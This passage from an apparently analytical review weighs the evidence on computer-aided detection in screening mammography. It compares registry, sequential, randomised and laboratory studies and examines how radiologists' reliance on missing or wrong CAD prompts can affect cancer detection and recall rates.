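The study also addressed two objections that Fenton's data could not rule out. All the images were digital, so poor scans of film could not have hidden a benefit. To allow for learning, Lehman and colleagues repeated the analysis without each radiologist's first year of CAD use and found no difference on any measure. Results were also similar when women were grouped by age, breast density, menopausal status or time since the last mammogram. In extremely dense breasts, where cancers are hard to see, sensitivity was 72.1% with CAD and 77.8% without. The figure without CAD is based on only 26 cancers, so this is weak evidence of harm, but there is no sign of a large benefit.

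False alarms had meanwhile disappeared as a problem. The three studies differ on this more than on anything else.

| | Examinations from 1998–2002 | Examinations from 1998–2006 | Examinations from 2003–2009 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Images | Mostly film | Film | Digital |
| Cancers among examinations read with CAD | 156 | 1,013 | 2,520 |
| Recall rate without CAD | 10.1% | 8.4% | 9.1% |
| Recall rate with CAD | 13.2% | 8.9% | 8.7% |

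The first two columns compare facilities before and after they installed CAD, and the third compares examinations read with and without it. The software may have improved, or radiologists may have learned to dismiss its prompts. The second possibility would also explain the lack of benefit, because a radiologist who dismisses nearly every prompt will dismiss some correct ones. Lehman and colleagues cite a reader study of digital mammograms in which CAD had no effect on radiologists' interpretations.

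One of their analyses did suggest that CAD made radiologists less accurate. They drew receiver operating characteristic curves for the 135 radiologists who had read at least one mammogram from a woman with cancer. Radiologists recall only a small share of healthy women, so the team measured the area under only the part of the curve that covers false-alarm rates seen in practice. This partial area, rescaled so that a perfect reader would score 1, was 0.84 with CAD and 0.88 without, a difference that chance alone would rarely produce (P = 0.0023).

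This result may be less certain than it appears. The model accounted for differences in how readily radiologists recalled women, but not for differences in accuracy among those working under the same condition. Radiologists' accuracy varies considerably, and many of those who read with CAD did not also read without it. If those who read without CAD happened to be more accurate, some of their skill would appear in the results as an effect of not using the software.

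### The same radiologists with and without CAD

One remedy is to compare the same radiologists' readings with and without CAD. The 107 radiologists who used CAD only some of the time read 337,572 examinations with it and 45,990 without. Some of them worked at one site that had CAD and another that didn't. Their sensitivity was 83.3% with CAD and 89.6% without it. Their specificity was similar in both cases, at 90.7% with CAD and 89.6% without.

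Lehman and colleagues report the difference in sensitivity as an odds ratio of 0.53. The odds of finding a cancer are the share found divided by the share missed. Without CAD, these radiologists found 89.6% of cancers and missed 10.4%, so the odds were about 8.6 to 1. With CAD, they found 83.3% and missed 16.7%, or 5.0 to 1. Dividing 5.0 by 8.6 gives 0.58. The published figure is slightly lower because the team compared cancers only with others read by the same radiologist, and adjusted for the woman's age, race or ethnicity, and time since her last mammogram.

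In 1,000 women with cancer, the percentages correspond to 833 cancers found with CAD and 896 without it, so the odds ratio of 0.53 does not mean that radiologists found half as many cancers with CAD. The change looks more serious in the number of missed cancers, which rises from 104 to 167, or by about 60%.

The 95% confidence interval for the odds ratio runs from 0.29 to 0.97. Starting from a sensitivity of 89.6%, CAD would have reduced it to 71% at the lower end of the interval and to 89.3% at the upper end. The data are therefore consistent with anything from a severe loss of sensitivity to a negligible one, and they only just exclude no effect.

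This uncertainty arises because there were few cancers among the mammograms that the 107 radiologists read without CAD. The paper does not give the number, but the rate for all examinations without CAD, 4.9 cancers per 1,000, suggests about 226. The radiologists would have missed about 24 of these at their sensitivity without CAD, 89.6%, and about 38 at the sensitivity seen with CAD. The apparent harm is therefore a difference of about 14 missed cancers, spread over 107 radiologists and up to seven years.

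Few of the radiologists can have contributed much to the comparison. The median radiologist in this group used CAD for 93% of her examinations. Radiologists in the group averaged about 3,600 examinations, and 7% of that is about 250, which would include roughly one cancer, too few to estimate a radiologist's unaided sensitivity. The result must depend heavily on the minority who often worked without CAD, and they may not be typical.

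The examinations read with and without CAD may also have differed. Lehman and colleagues acknowledge that radiologists may have used the software preferentially for difficult mammograms, which would make sensitivity lower with CAD even if the software did no harm. Sites with and without CAD may have differed in their patients, in their equipment or in how rushed the radiologists were. Comparing each radiologist's readings with and without CAD controls for differences in skill between radiologists, but not for differences in where and when each one worked.

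How often women come for screening is one such difference, and the registries record it. In the study as a whole, 73% of the women examined with CAD had had a mammogram about a year before, compared with 58% of the others. A cancer that has had only a year to grow since the last normal result is harder to see. Among examinations read without CAD, sensitivity was 84% for women last screened a year before and 95% for those last screened two years before. The researchers could adjust for the screening interval, but not for unrecorded factors, such as a radiologist's decision to switch the software on for a difficult case.

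Lehman and colleagues treat the finding as a subgroup result and advise caution. In their accepted manuscript, they nonetheless concluded that CAD "may result in missed cancers", a phrase missing from the published article's conclusion as quoted by The ASCO Post. The more modest version seems right, because the comparison is too fragile to establish that CAD made these radiologists miss more cancers. It is still a reason to worry about reliance on CAD and to test for it directly. The partial areas under the curve add little support, since both analyses draw on many of the same examinations.

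If the effect is real, some radiologists must have stopped using CAD strictly as a second reader, either by searching less carefully at the first look or by feeling reassured when there was no prompt. Lehman and colleagues favour this kind of explanation, citing a reader study by Taplin and colleagues in which radiologists were less likely to call a visible lesion abnormal if CAD had left it unmarked.

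### What registry data can and cannot show

The main comparison is more reliable because it includes far more cancers. Its adjusted odds ratio for sensitivity was 0.81 (95% confidence interval 0.60 to 1.10). Radiologists achieved a sensitivity of 87.3% without CAD, so this interval corresponds to a sensitivity of about 80% to 88% with CAD. The result is therefore consistent with a substantial loss, but with a gain of only about one percentage point. In 1998 the FDA had expected a gain of almost eight points, although that figure also counted cancers that radiologists would have found at a later screen.

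This estimates the net effect of having CAD available at the time of reading, provided the adjustments made the two groups of examinations comparable. It is the effect that matters most to a woman deciding where to go for screening, or to an insurer deciding whether to pay. Unlike a laboratory test of correct use, the estimate reflects everything radiologists do with the software in practice, including using it in ways the label forbids.

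Only random assignment could remove the doubt about comparability. Ferris Hall, a Boston radiologist who wrote the editorial on Fenton's first study, called for larger controlled trials that would also count deaths from breast cancer. According to MDedge's *Computer-Aided Detection Cut Mammogram Accuracy*, he expected them to be expensive and possibly out of date by the time they finished. The one large randomised trial that Lehman and colleagues mention took place in Europe and compared a single reader using CAD with two readers working without it, so it could not show what CAD adds to a single American radiologist's reading.

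A net effect near zero can also have different causes. Radiologists may ignore the prompts, so CAD changes nothing. Or they may find some cancers because of correct prompts and miss about as many others because they rely on the software. Researchers cannot tell from the registries which is happening, but the remedies would differ. If radiologists ignore the prompts, the software needs to produce fewer and more accurate ones. If they rely on the prompts too much, better software may make the problem worse, because radiologists have less reason to look for mistakes when mistakes are rarer.

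To distinguish the two, researchers would need to know where the prompts fell on each image and how a radiologist would have read the same case without them. The registries link each examination to a decision and an outcome, but none of the three analyses includes the prompts. The analyses therefore cannot identify a woman whose cancer went unmarked and whose radiologist would have recalled her without the software. Experiments that control the prompts can at least show how often this happens in a set of test cases.

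These studies also cannot show whether years of working with CAD weaken a radiologist's own ability to find cancer. Radiologists may find fewer cancers with the software running because they pay less attention, and their attention may recover as soon as they work without it. A lasting loss of skill would make a radiologist's unaided readings less sensitive than they were before she started using CAD, but none of the three studies tracked individual radiologists in this way. The 107 radiologists who read both with and without CAD found 89.6% of cancers when they read without it, slightly more than the 87.3% for all unaided readings, so there is no sign that CAD had weakened their skill. But some of those unaided readings may date from before their clinics installed the software.

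## The studies that found a benefit and why results differ

Unlike the registries, some studies recorded the radiologist's judgment both before and after she saw the prompts. Freer and Ulissey published one in 2001, from a community breast centre in Plano, Texas. They used the sequential design that FDA describes for reader studies, but applied it to real screening. Much of the evidence in favour of CAD comes from studies of this kind.

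### A second reading after the prompts

Freer and Ulissey's study covered 12,860 women screened in one year. The radiologists found 41 cancers at the first reading and eight more after they looked at the CAD prompts, a gain of 19.5%. The recall rate rose from 6.5% to 7.7%. Freer told a radiology conference that no other new technology had raised his centre's detection rate by 20% at one time, according to CancerNetwork. He also said that CAD had not unduly raised recalls (AuntMinnie's *Microcalcifications can’t escape CAD-enhanced mammography*). That is a fair reading of his numbers, because the prompts led to about 154 extra recalls, or 19 for each extra cancer, while the first reading led to about 20 for each cancer found.

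Eight cancers is a small number, though, and by chance it might have been four. Later studies mostly found smaller gains. AuntMinnieEurope's *CARS* (2011), a report of a talk by Nishikawa, describes several years of results around 10%, followed by results around 5%. Nishikawa pooled seven large sequential studies and found that radiologists detected 9.3% more cancers after seeing the prompts and recalled 12.4% more women. The share of recalled women who had cancer barely changed, from 5.0% to 4.9%. Elsewhere, the same article gives the average gain in sequential studies as 5.3% and doesn't explain why this differs from the 9.3% figure.

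If those figures hold in clinical practice, CAD is useful. A radiologist using it would find roughly one extra cancer for every eleven she finds alone, and the additional recalls would be nearly as likely to reveal cancer as the ones she already makes.

### Why a sequential study cannot reveal reliance

The sequential design has an advantage over the registry comparisons. The same radiologist reads the same images minutes apart, so differences between women, clinics or radiologists cannot explain the result. Levman (2013) argues in *Test Sensitivity in the Computer-Aided Detection of Breast Cancer* that one can be confident in a comparison of the two readings on these grounds.

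The FDA recognises that a radiologist who expects prompts may search less carefully at the first reading. The second reading can't reveal any resulting loss in detection, because the rules for second-reader use let her add recalls but not withdraw them, so the number of cancers found can only stay the same or go up.

An invented example shows how far this can mislead. Suppose that 100 cancers are visible on a year's mammograms.

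| Invented example | Found at first reading | Added after prompts | Found in total | Gain that a sequential study would report |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No software in the clinic | 80 | – | 80 | – |
| Software, search unchanged | 80 | 4 | 84 | 5% |
| Software, less careful search | 70 | 8 | 78 | 11% |

In the last row, the radiologist at first overlooks ten cancers that she would have found without the software. Prompts then lead her to four of them and to four others that she would have missed on her own. She finds 78 cancers in total, two fewer than she would have found without CAD. A sequential study would report a gain of 11%, more than twice the gain it would report for the radiologist whom the software did help.

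Pooling more studies of this kind doesn't help, because none of them can produce a negative result. Nishikawa used resampling to estimate the uncertainty in his 9.3% and got a range of 6.3% to 12.9%, but with this design the range could never have gone below zero.

A sequential study can detect the opposite kind of mistake, in which the radiologist accepts a false prompt and recalls a healthy woman. Those recalls appear at the second reading, and the studies counted them.

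Nishikawa described radiologists in a hurry who give the mammogram a cursory first reading, check the prompts and only then read it properly. But he also described a bias in the other direction. A radiologist who knows that colleagues will see her results may search harder than usual, to avoid embarrassment when her reading is compared with the software's prompts. Her first reading would then be better than her everyday reading, and the study would understate what CAD adds. He thought the published studies could not show which bias, if either, affected their results.

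There is some evidence for the second. *What's the Control in Studies Measuring the Effect of Computer-Aided Detection (CAD)* analysed two experiments in which readers interpreted the same cases unaided twice, once in a separate session and once immediately before seeing the prompts. In the larger experiment, 19 readers looked for polyps on CT scans of the colon. They identified 46.6% of patients with polyps in the separate session, 48.7% when prompts were about to follow, and 52.1% with the prompts. Readers did slightly better unaided when they expected help, so comparing their results just before and after the prompts made the benefit look smaller than it was (3.4 percentage points instead of 5.5). In the other experiment, three radiologists looking for lung nodules on chest X-rays showed an even smaller difference in the same direction.

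This counts against the idea that people relax automatically as soon as a machine is due to check their work. It is weaker evidence about screening, because the readers knew they were in an experiment and weren't working through a day's list of mammograms, nearly all normal, with software they had used for years. I would not expect readers in such an experiment to take the cursory look that Nishikawa described.

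### From two readers to one reader with CAD

Matthew Gromet's study did not use the sequential design. His practice in Charlotte, North Carolina, had two radiologists read every screening mammogram until 2003, when it switched to one radiologist using the ImageChecker. *Study finds that CAD improves mammography's sensitivity* (Yee, 2008) reports that Gromet compared 112,413 examinations from the double-reading years with 118,808 read with CAD. The same nine radiologists were the first readers in the earlier period and the only readers in the later one. The last column of the table, which is not Gromet's, gives the number of cancers the practice knew about, calculated by dividing the cancers found by the sensitivity.

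| | Recall rate | Sensitivity | Cancers found per 1,000 | Known cancers per 1,000 (calculated) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First of two readers | 10.2% | 81.4% | 4.12 | 5.06 |
| Both readers | 11.9% | 88.0% | 4.46 | 5.07 |
| One reader with CAD | 10.6% | 90.4% | 4.20 | 4.65 |

A radiologist with CAD had a sensitivity nine percentage points higher than the first reader's and slightly higher than that of two readers together. But she found only 2% more cancers than the first reader, and 6% fewer than the two readers together.

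The last column explains most of the conflict. In the double-reading years, the second reader found an extra 0.34 cancers per 1,000, which counted as misses for the first reader. After 2003 nobody read the mammograms again, so a cancer that the radiologist overlooked with CAD counted as a miss only if it was found otherwise during follow-up. If the second reader's extra cancers had stayed unknown, the first reader's sensitivity would have been 4.12 out of 4.73, or 87%. Some of them would have been found anyway, so the fair figure is between 81% and 87%, and CAD's advantage is between three and nine percentage points.

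Levman thought that counting problems hardly affected this study, because the second reader had revealed the earlier misses. That is true of the double-reading years, but misses were counted more leniently in the CAD years, which favours the software.

Gromet's first reader also differed from a radiologist working alone, because she knew that a colleague would read the mammogram after her. She therefore had the same reason to relax as a radiologist who expects CAD prompts. The two periods followed one another, so any other change in the practice or its patients could have affected the comparison. Gromet described the study as historical and said that randomly assigning women to a single reader without CAD would be ethically difficult.

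His results, like the later registry studies, suggest that experienced users of CAD may well cause fewer false alarms, which is relevant to one argument about the American registries. His radiologists had each read an average of 13,201 examinations with CAD, compared with 821 for those in Fenton's first study, and their recall rate with CAD was only slightly above the first reader's.

### CADET II

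In *Single Reading with Computer-Aided Detection for Screening Mammography*, Gilbert, Astley and colleagues (2008) also tested whether software could replace a second reader, using a randomised trial called CADET II. Earlier studies had found that a second reader increased the number of cancers detected by 4 to 14%, and a meta-analysis put the increase at 10%, but second readers are expensive.

The team enrolled 31,057 women having routine film mammograms at three English centres. Of every 30 women, they randomly assigned one to double reading, one to a single reader with CAD, and 28 to both. The main comparison used the last group, in which two readers interpreted each woman's mammograms in the usual way and another reader interpreted them with CAD. Because both methods were used on the same mammograms, differences between women could not affect the result.

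The team analysed 28,204 women, among whom there were 227 cancers. Double reading found 199 (87.7%) and the single reader with CAD found 198 (87.2%). The recall rate was 3.4% with double reading and 3.9% with CAD, so the single reader with CAD recalled about 140 more women for almost the same number of cancers. The tumours found only by double reading did not differ significantly in pathology from those found only by the single reader with CAD.

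The two methods found nearly the same number of cancers, but they disagreed on 57 of them. According to *Is single reading with computer-aided detection (CAD) as good as double reading*, both methods found 170 cancers, only double reading found another 29, and only the reader with CAD found another 28. These three numbers add up to 227, so the percentages are shares of the cancers that at least one method detected. Cancers that both methods missed are not counted, so the true sensitivities must be lower.

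CADET II shows that a single experienced reader with CAD can roughly match two readers, with somewhat more recalls. This evidence comes only from experienced readers, as all 27 had at least six years' practice and read more than 5,000 examinations a year. The match is also approximate, since the 95% confidence interval for the difference in sensitivity runs from 7.4 percentage points worse with CAD to 6.6 points better. Two much smaller studies described in the same review found slightly fewer cancers with CAD than with double reading, though neither difference was statistically significant.

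The trial leaves open whether CAD makes a single reader any better, because it had no group in which one reader worked alone. Its margin of error is also too wide to infer a benefit from the fact that one reader with CAD matched two readers, who together find more cancers than one. If a second reader increases the number of cancers found by 10%, one of these readers alone would have found about 80% of the 227 cancers, which is also about the lower end of the confidence interval for a reader with CAD. If the increase is only 4%, a reader alone would have found 84%, well inside the interval. The trial's best estimate does suggest that CAD helped, but the data are also compatible with a very skilled reader who gained almost nothing from it.

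Gilbert and colleagues said that their results applied to programmes with double reading, and that where single reading was standard, CAD had "the potential" to raise detection to the level of double reading (HealthDay). MASAI, a later Swedish trial of a deep-learning tool, also used double reading as its comparison.

The trial also could not measure reliance directly. It scored final decisions, so any cancer a reader missed because she trusted the software counted against CAD. But without the same reader's unaided decision, nobody can tell such a miss from an ordinary one. Nishikawa also pointed out that the team withheld prompts in a small fraction of cases, and that readers knew this might happen. He considered this a clever way to keep them alert. As in the MammoReader study, the precaution may have prevented some of the reliance that would occur in a clinic.

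### The 2008 meta-analysis and the quarrel over designs

In *Computer aids and human second reading as interventions in screening mammography*, Paul Taylor and Henry Potts of University College London combined the results of ten studies that compared single reading with and without CAD, and seventeen that compared double with single reading. They reported odds ratios, where 1 means no difference. CAD increased recalls (95% confidence interval 1.09 to 1.12), but its gain in cancer detection was not statistically significant (0.96 to 1.13). Double reading in which disagreements went to arbitration increased detection (1.02 to 1.15) and reduced recalls (0.92 to 0.96).

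In a conference abstract on the same work, Taylor and Potts saw "strong grounds" for preferring double reading with arbitration. The case for it rests mainly on recalls. The two intervals for detection overlap almost completely, so they do not support the conclusion that human second readers find cancers and CAD does not. The effect on recall also varied considerably between studies, so the very narrow interval for CAD overstates the certainty of the estimate.

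Nishikawa rejected the meta-analysis because it combined sequential studies with comparisons of periods before and after clinics installed CAD. A before-and-after comparison can miss a real benefit, since finding cancers earlier raises the detection rate only temporarily. Levman uses an invented screening centre to show that measured sensitivity can also understate the benefit. Each year the centre finds 800 cancers, and another 200 are discovered after a negative mammogram, so its sensitivity is 80%. CAD then finds 100 more that would otherwise have gone undetected until the next screen, and measured sensitivity rises to 900 out of 1,100, or 81.8%. But the centre was also missing 100 such cancers a year before it had CAD, and nobody counted them. Including them lowers the earlier sensitivity to 800 out of 1,100, or 72.7%, so CAD improved sensitivity by about nine points, although the measured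 rise was less than two.

This is a good reason not to treat Fenton's sensitivity figures as proof that CAD was useless. Levman goes further and concludes that CAD does help, but a study that would have missed a benefit is not evidence that there was one. He proposes looking instead at the detection rate in the first year or round with CAD, when the additional cancers should appear. Fenton's first study comes close to that test, because its facilities had used CAD for only 18 months on average. If Levman's example held, they would have found an eighth more cancers with CAD. The actual rise was about 1%, but they found only about 130 cancers using CAD, too few to rule out the larger rise.

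If the before-and-after studies were discarded, as Nishikawa wanted, the pooled estimate would depend on studies that cannot detect a loss of vigilance, but keeping them makes any real gain look smaller. The favourable and unfavourable results therefore differ partly because the studies compare CAD with different things, as the table shows.

| Design and example | Comparator | Result with CAD | Reliance effects it could or could not detect |
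|---|---|---|---|
| Sequential reading (Freer and Ulissey) | The same radiologist's reading just before the prompts | 19.5% more cancers; recall rate up from 6.5% to 7.7% | Detects recalls due to false prompts. Cannot detect a less careful first search. |
| Switch from double reading (Gromet) | The first reader, and both readers, in earlier years | 4.20 cancers per 1,000, against 4.12 for the first reader and 4.46 for both | Includes any loss in the total, but cannot isolate it. The first reader also expected help. |
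| Paired readings within a randomised trial (CADET II) | Two readers of the same mammograms | 198 of 227 cancers, against 199; recall rate 3.9%, against 3.4% | Could detect a large shortfall against two readers. Cannot detect a loss relative to the same reader alone. |
| Before and after installation (Fenton) | The same facilities without CAD | No clear gain in detection; more recalls | Could detect a large net loss. Cannot separate it from the gains due to correct prompts. |
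| Examinations with and without CAD (Lehman and colleagues) | Other examinations from the same years | No gain overall; lower sensitivity among radiologists who worked both ways | Could detect a net loss if the examinations were comparable. Cannot link it to missing prompts. |
| Separate sessions in a laboratory (*What's the Control in Studies Measuring the Effect of Computer-Aided Detection (CAD)*) | The same readers and cases, with no prompts to follow | Sensitivity for patients with polyps up from 46.6% to 52.1% | Could detect a net loss under test conditions. Averages can hide losses on cases that the software misses. |

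## The London experiments on wrong and missing prompts

One British trial recorded where the prompts fell on each image and what the same reader decided without them, data that the American registries lack. Paul Taylor's team ran the trial and reported in 2004 that CAD had no effect on average. The group at City University then obtained the raw data, separated correct prompts from wrong ones, and ran two experiments of its own with cancers that CAD had missed.

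### Fifty readers, with and without CAD

Taylor, Champness and colleagues, in *Impact of computer-aided detection prompts on the sensitivity and specificity*, assessed R2's ImageChecker for the British screening programme. They wanted to know whether radiographers and other less qualified readers could replace a radiologist as second reader with the help of CAD. Thirty radiologists, 15 radiographers and five breast clinicians each read 180 cases once with CAD and once without, in random order and at least a week apart.

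Sixty of the 180 women had cancer. Screening had found 40 of the cancers, and the other 20 were interval cancers that a panel of radiologists later judged visible on the screening films. Participants always had the films, and in the CAD sessions they also had a paper printout showing the prompts. The team told them to examine the films in the normal way before looking at the prompts.

Without CAD, readers recalled 75.3% of the women with cancer and 18.3% of the healthy women. With CAD, they recalled 75.8% of the women with cancer and 18.2% of the healthy women. Taylor, Champness and colleagues suggested in *Impact of computer-aided detection prompts on screening mammography* that the software produced too many false prompts, was poor at finding subtle cancers, and could not help readers judge what they had seen. They thought readers might use it better with more practice.

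The trial would also have shown no effect if readers had ignored the prompts. Alberdi, Povyakalo and colleagues (2005), in *Use of computer-aided detection (CAD) tools in screening mammography*, checked this by separating the 45 cancers that CAD had marked correctly from the 15 that it hadn't. Without CAD, readers made 741 wrong decisions about cancers, 314 of them on cancers that CAD had marked correctly. If they had acted on every correct prompt and done no worse on the other cancers, their sensitivity would have risen by 10.5 percentage points, but it rose by half a point.

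The table counts the cases in which a reader reached different decisions about the same cancer with and without CAD.

| Cancers | Missed without CAD, recalled with it | Recalled without CAD, missed with it |
|---|---|---|
| Correctly marked | 147 | 113 |
| Not correctly marked | 73 | 89 |

With CAD, readers recalled nearly half of the correctly marked cancers that they had missed without it. But they also missed 113 that they had previously recalled, which offset most of the gain. Many of these changes probably had nothing to do with the software, because experts who read a difficult mammogram twice often disagree with themselves. But chance alone should produce about as many changes for the better as for the worse. Changes for the better were more common when CAD was right, and changes for the worse were more common when it was wrong. If the prompts had no influence, a difference this large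 would occur about 3% of the time (P = 0.027). That calculation assumes that the decisions were independent, but they all came from the same 50 people and 60 cancers, so the evidence is weaker than the P value suggests.

The effect on healthy women was clearer. When CAD placed no prompts on a normal case, readers wrongly recalled 9.7% of the women, compared with 15.5% when they read the same cases without CAD. When CAD did place prompts, the rate hardly changed (20.0% with CAD and 18.9% without). Readers seem to have treated a missing prompt as reassurance, which spared some healthy women unnecessary tests.

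### A test set on which CAD mostly failed

The trial had too few unmarked cancers to show whether the same reassurance led readers to miss cancers. Alberdi and colleagues therefore obtained 60 new cases from R2's files, 30 of them with cancer. CAD had marked 10 of the cancers correctly, marked 11 only in the wrong places, and left 9 unmarked. Twenty readers from the trial interpreted all 60 cases with CAD, without being told that it would fail on two-thirds of the cancers.

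The researchers only wanted to estimate how often readers make mistakes when the software does, so they had not planned a comparison without CAD. But the readers using CAD recalled 52% of the cancers. The researchers then asked 19 other readers to interpret the same cases without CAD, to find out whether the cases were simply very hard. This second group recalled 68%.

| Cases | Number | Correct decisions with CAD | Correct decisions without CAD |
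|---|---|---|---|
| Cancers, correctly marked | 10 | 81% | 90% |
| Cancers, incorrectly marked | 11 | 53% | 66% |
| Cancers, unmarked | 9 | 21% | 46% |
| Normal cases with prompts | 12 | 92% | 87% |
| Normal cases without prompts | 18 | 94% | 88% |

Readers with and without CAD differed most on the unmarked cancers. All 20 readers with CAD missed two of these cancers. Of the 19 readers without CAD, six recalled one of them and four recalled the other.

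Some of the cancers may have been invisible on a mammogram. Six senior readers looked at the films again, this time knowing where each cancer was, and based on their comments the researchers classed six cancers as probably undetectable. When those six were excluded, sensitivity was 61% with CAD and 73% without it. For unmarked cancers it was 33% with CAD and 54% without, and for incorrectly marked ones it was 55% and 67%. All three differences were statistically significant, but only five unmarked cancers remained in the analysis.

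The six excluded cancers may not all have been invisible. The published percentages imply that readers without CAD recalled the women who had them nearly half the time, although they recalled only 14% of healthy women. The readers may have seen some of the cancers, or they may have recalled the women because of something else on the films.

It is harder to know how much of the gap between the two groups CAD caused. The researchers could not assign readers at random, because they decided to recruit the second group only after seeing the first group's results. Twelve of the 20 readers with CAD were radiologists, compared with six of the 19 without it. The readers without CAD did better even on the cancers that CAD had marked correctly, and they recalled more healthy women, so they may have been more willing to recall women in general.

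The odds of a recall support this suspicion. Leaving out the six doubtful cancers, the odds were about 2.4 times as high without CAD as with it for unmarked cancers, 2.1 times for correctly marked cancers and 1.7 times for incorrectly marked ones. For healthy women, they were about twice as high without CAD (1.7 times for cases with prompts and 2.1 times for cases without). If readers had reacted specifically to missing prompts, the ratio should have been much larger for unmarked cancers than for correctly marked ones. CAD might still have caused the general difference, if readers who expected help became more reluctant to recall. But the two groups might also have differed in this way before the experiment began.

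The trial's comparison is fairer because the same people read each case with and without CAD. On the 15 cancers that CAD had failed to mark correctly, their sensitivity was 42.9% without CAD and 40.6% with it, a difference that could easily be due to chance. This loss is much smaller than in the later experiment, although most of the 15 cancers had prompts in the wrong places and only a few had no prompts.

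CAD's failure rate in the later experiment was also artificial. R2's software normally marked most cancers, as the readers knew from the trial. If it fails on 10% of cancers and readers lose 12 to 21 percentage points of sensitivity on those, overall sensitivity falls by only one or two points. Useful prompts on the other 90% could easily make up for that loss.

Still, it is worrying that, without feedback, some experienced readers could not tell that a tool they knew was failing on most of the cancers. Ten of the 20 returned a questionnaire that asked them to compare the new cases with the ones in the trial. Four thought CAD had missed the same proportion of cancers as before, and five thought its prompts had become more useful because fewer were distracting.

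### How a reader comes to miss an unmarked cancer

One explanation is that the reader cuts her search short. Psychologists who studied automation bias in simulated flight tasks attributed omission errors to a loss of vigilance. Similarly, a reader who has learned that CAD marks nearly every cancer may look only briefly at a mammogram without prompts.

Alternatively, she may see the cancer, feel unsure about it, and decide that it is harmless because CAD has not marked it. She is then using CAD to interpret a finding, which R2 did not design it to do. Sociologists who watched and filmed readers during the trial and in clinics saw this happen. One reader said of a doubtful case that "without the prompt I'd probably let it go", and decided to recall the woman. Others gave the lack of a prompt as a reason not to recall. In the 2005 paper, Alberdi and colleagues thought it plausible that readers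 shorten their search, but said they had found no evidence of this in the trial or in the later experiment.

The marks that readers made during the trial provide more detailed evidence. For each case, readers had drawn the position of every feature that concerned them and rated how suspicious it was. Alberdi, Povyakalo and colleagues (2008), in *CAD in mammography*, traced these marks from 2,889 paper reports onto transparencies to transfer them to a database. They then studied the 45 cancers that at least one reader had missed. These contained 82 cancerous features, of which CAD had correctly marked 48.

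With CAD, readers were 4.7 percentage points less likely to draw any mark on features without a correct prompt, and 3.7 points less likely to rate them as suspicious. For correctly prompted features, they were 1.6 points more likely to draw a mark and 2.0 points more likely to rate the feature as suspicious. All four changes were statistically significant. The results suggest that the effect is small. They are better evidence of reliance than the comparison between two groups of readers, because the same people read the same films with and without CAD.

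The marks cannot show which explanation is right, because a reader who drew nothing on a cancer may never have looked at it, or may have looked and decided that it wasn't worth marking. Researchers would have to track readers' eyes to tell the difference, as some later experiments did.

Counting recalls overstates how many cancers the readers found. The same records show that in about one in seven recalls of women with these cancers, the reader had marked something other than the cancer as the most suspicious feature, and further tests might not have found the real tumour. Such recalls occurred 196 times with CAD and 196 times without it, so they don't bias the comparison.

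False prompts may also do harm by distracting readers. In a handbook chapter, Alberdi and colleagues suggest that false prompts take up time readers need for the rest of the image, or that readers trust a correct prompt less when obviously wrong ones surround it. This could explain why some readers with CAD missed cancers that it had marked correctly. Alberdi and colleagues also suggest that readers who expect prompts let doubtful cases pass at the first look, which would fit the general reluctance to recall in the 2004 experiment.

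### What a missing prompt is worth

A missing prompt greatly lowers the chance of cancer in an average case, so readers may be acting rationally when they treat it as evidence in a doubtful one. This would explain why experienced readers do it, and why telling them to stop might not work. To see how strong the evidence is, suppose a reader has finished her first look and thinks a woman has a 10% chance of having cancer. Suppose also that CAD marks 90% of cancers and leaves 27% of normal cases without a prompt.

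Among 1,000 women with mammograms as doubtful as this one, 100 have cancer and 900 do not. The next table shows how CAD would divide them.

| | Cancer | No cancer | Chance of cancer |
|---|---|---|---|
| No prompt | 10 | 243 | 4.0% |
| Prompt | 90 | 657 | 12.0% |
| All women | 100 | 900 | 10.0% |

Bayes' rule gives the same result. The odds of cancer after seeing the software's output equal the odds beforehand multiplied by the ratio of the share of cancers with that output to the share of normal cases with it. The odds start at 1 to 9. The absence of a prompt multiplies them by 0.10/0.27, which reduces the chance of cancer to about 4%. A prompt multiplies them by 0.90/0.73, which raises the chance only to about 12%.

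A reader who recalls women at 10% but not at 4% would therefore change her decision because a prompt was missing, while a prompt would make almost no difference to her. The official instructions for CAD ask her to do the reverse. She is supposed to respond to a prompt, which is weak evidence, and ignore a missing prompt, which is stronger evidence. Alberdi and colleagues thought in 2005 that ignoring missing prompts might be psychologically impossible, and also a mistake if they are informative. They suggested teaching readers a rule that gives a missing prompt roughly the right weight.

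The calculation is approximate. It uses the 27% specificity that Alberdi and colleagues reported for the 2004 test set, but their table shows 18 of the 30 normal cases without prompts, which is 60%. The lower figure is closer to CAD's usual performance. The calculation also assumes that CAD leaves the whole case unmarked whenever it misses a cancer. Often it puts prompts in the wrong places instead, so fewer than 10% of cancers have no prompt, and a missing prompt is on average more reassuring than the calculation suggests. These figures also describe prompts anywhere on the images, while a reader usually wants to know about one particular spot.

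Finally, the calculation assumes that CAD works as well on doubtful mammograms as on all the others, and the trial suggests that it does not. Without CAD, readers missed 14% of the cancers that the software had marked correctly and 57% of those that it had not. Povyakalo and colleagues report that CAD correctly marked 37 of the 45 cancers that most readers found unaided, but only four of the 15 that at least half of them missed. (These add up to 41, while the same paper elsewhere gives a total of 45 correctly marked cancers, so the shares are approximate.)

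A missing prompt is reassuring only if CAD leaves cancers unmarked less often than it leaves normal cases unmarked. Suppose it leaves 27% of the harder cancers unmarked, the same rate as for normal cases. Among the 1,000 women, 27 with cancer and 243 without would then have no prompt. The chance of cancer among these 270 women is still 10%, so the missing prompt should not change the reader's estimate. If she applies the average figures, she will wrongly think the chance is 4%.

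The trial's figures suggest that this could happen. CAD left one or two cancers unmarked in each of the three test sets, or three to six in all. If these were all among the 15 harder cancers, CAD left 20 to 40% of the harder ones unmarked, about the same share as among normal cases. A reader doesn't know whether a doubtful mammogram shows a hard cancer, an easier one or none, so the right estimate probably lies between 4% and 10%. But she can't work it out from CAD's overall sensitivity, the figure manufacturers advertise.

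The London group concluded that developers should tune the software to find the cancers that people miss, even if it found fewer cancers overall. Such a program would help readers more often, and the absence of a prompt would be more informative when they were unsure. The group also proposed adding a few cases with wrong output to readers' normal work to remind them how the software fails, although it recognised that this would be controversial.

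### Stronger readers and harder cancers

If CAD helps with easy cancers and hinders with hard ones, its effect may also depend on who uses it. To examine this, Povyakalo and colleagues reanalysed the trial's data, giving each cancer and each reader a score.

A cancer's difficulty, *d*, is the share of the 50 readers who missed it without CAD. Every reader found 18 of the 60 cancers, so those have a difficulty of zero. A reader's ability, *s*, is her sensitivity plus her specificity minus 1, also measured without CAD. A reader who recalls 80% of women with cancer and 20% of healthy women scores 0.8 + 0.8 − 1 = 0.6. Someone who recalls women at random scores zero, and a perfect reader scores 1. The readers' scores ranged from 0.37 to 0.76.

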